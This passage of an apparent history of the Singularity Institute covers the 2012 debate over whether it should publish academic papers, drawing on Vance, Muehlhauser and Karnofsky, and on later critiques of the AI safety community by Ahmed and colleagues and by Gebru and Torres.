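In June 2012 Alyssa Vance attacked the whole approach in a LessWrong post called "Why Academic Papers Are a Terrible Discussion Forum". She argued that papers take months or years to appear, that few people outside universities can get them and that hardly anyone reads them. She could not remember a paper ever persuading her of an informal philosophical argument. She also wrote that papers have little prestige outside a small part of society and that academia rewards conformity. The community's ideas about Friendly AI had come from conversations and mailing lists, and she saw no reason to change a method that had worked.

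Muehlhauser replied that he no longer agreed with either of his posts from 2011. He pointed out that almost all discussion of Friendly AI already took place outside papers, and that papers were not meant to advance the theory. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and Paul Christiano, and they had discussed more than a 20-page paper could cover because they shared so much unwritten background. This gave the four colleagues a good reason to prefer talking, but it also meant that an outsider could neither join in nor find out whether they were right.

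He thought that papers served other purposes. They attracted busy people who used peer review as a filter, spared the staff from explaining the same things to every interested person, and gave the Institute some prestige with the people it cared about. They also showed that the Institute could do serious research, and forced its writers to be clear and to use the existing literature. He observed that CEV cited nothing, although philosophers had discussed its subject for centuries, and that the chapter with Helm looked "much less crankish" than *Creating Friendly AI*.

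He had not thought to put original research on the list, though he added that papers sometimes produced some. If an editor asked for 30 hours of revisions that he thought did not improve a paper, the Institute would publish it elsewhere. Academics often cannot do this, because their careers depend on particular journals. This freedom saved the Institute time, but it also left its authors to decide which criticism to act on.

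Vance asked for the names of people whom papers had brought in. Muehlhauser named two, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, and said he did not yet have permission to share the others. Matheny later ran the American intelligence agencies' research organisation and then the RAND Corporation, so bringing in even one such reader could matter a great deal. But "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's article on the value of the distant future, had brought in both men. Bostrom had published it in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003 and also put it on his website, so it is unclear whether publication in a journal helped to bring them in.

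Bostrom's papers had made another commenter much more interested in the subject, partly because they had passed peer review, but more because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained. Vance pointed out that a paper can be all three without appearing in a journal. Muehlhauser answered that writing such papers took more effort than she imagined and that Yudkowsky found this kind of work very difficult.

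Some academics thought Vance had misunderstood what papers are for. A psychologist said that researchers use them to find out what other laboratories have done, not to exchange ideas quickly. Someone else said that publication fixes one version of an argument, so critics do not waste time on a draft the author has already changed.

### Karnofsky on endorsements

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had published a long criticism of the Institute the month before Vance's post. He wrote that its claims were so important that it should have been able to win more impressive endorsements if it argued for them well. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement in which either agreed with the Institute's specific views, and their Summit talks gave him the impression that they disagreed. Muehlhauser responded that Karnofsky's objections were either correct or ones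 the Institute had not yet answered in "clear argumentative writing". Without good papers, even a willing expert would have had little to endorse, though such papers might not have been enough to win the endorsements.

### How later scholars saw it

In April 2024 the online journal *First Monday* published two critical articles on the movement that had grown out of groups such as the Institute. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share convictions and ways of deciding what is true. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their view, building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, so anyone evaluating the field's claims has to understand the culture behind them.

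Much of what Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 fits this description. The Institute's researchers worked out their ideas in private conversations and on a forum they helped to run, looked for new colleagues among its readers, and then used papers to present the results to outsiders. They had ordinary reasons for this, including speed, cost and a shortage of people who could write for journals. But a group can suffer from a lack of outside critics even when it has good reasons for avoiding them. Ahmed and colleagues were also studying a much richer field, with large grants and many institutions, so not all of its habits should be attributed to the Institute of 2012, whose director had recently been an intern.

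Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a harsher argument in the same issue. They traced the desire to build AGI to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and the rationalist community around LessWrong, and argued that these movements had their roots in twentieth-century eugenics. The Institute did have close ties to transhumanism, but an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true, and eugenics does little to explain why the Institute had no journal articles in 2011. Yudkowsky's explanation, that only he and Shulman could write them, is simpler and fits the record better.

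Gebru and Torres's attention to wealthy backers is more useful here. A university researcher who never publishes in journals usually loses the chance of a permanent post, but the Institute had raised hundreds of thousands of dollars a year from Thiel and others without publishing a journal article. Muehlhauser's first reason for wanting to publish in journals was that donors would notice the difference. The Institute's most important donors had already shown that they did not insist on it, so the Institute could treat peer review as optional.

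His second reason, that journals would make its ideas look less like those of a cult, has held up better. Years later, people on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory was the work of cranks. One of them came across Soares and Levinstein's article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, guessed that the journal rejects about 95 per cent of submissions, and thought the article alone took the theory "well out of the crank zone".
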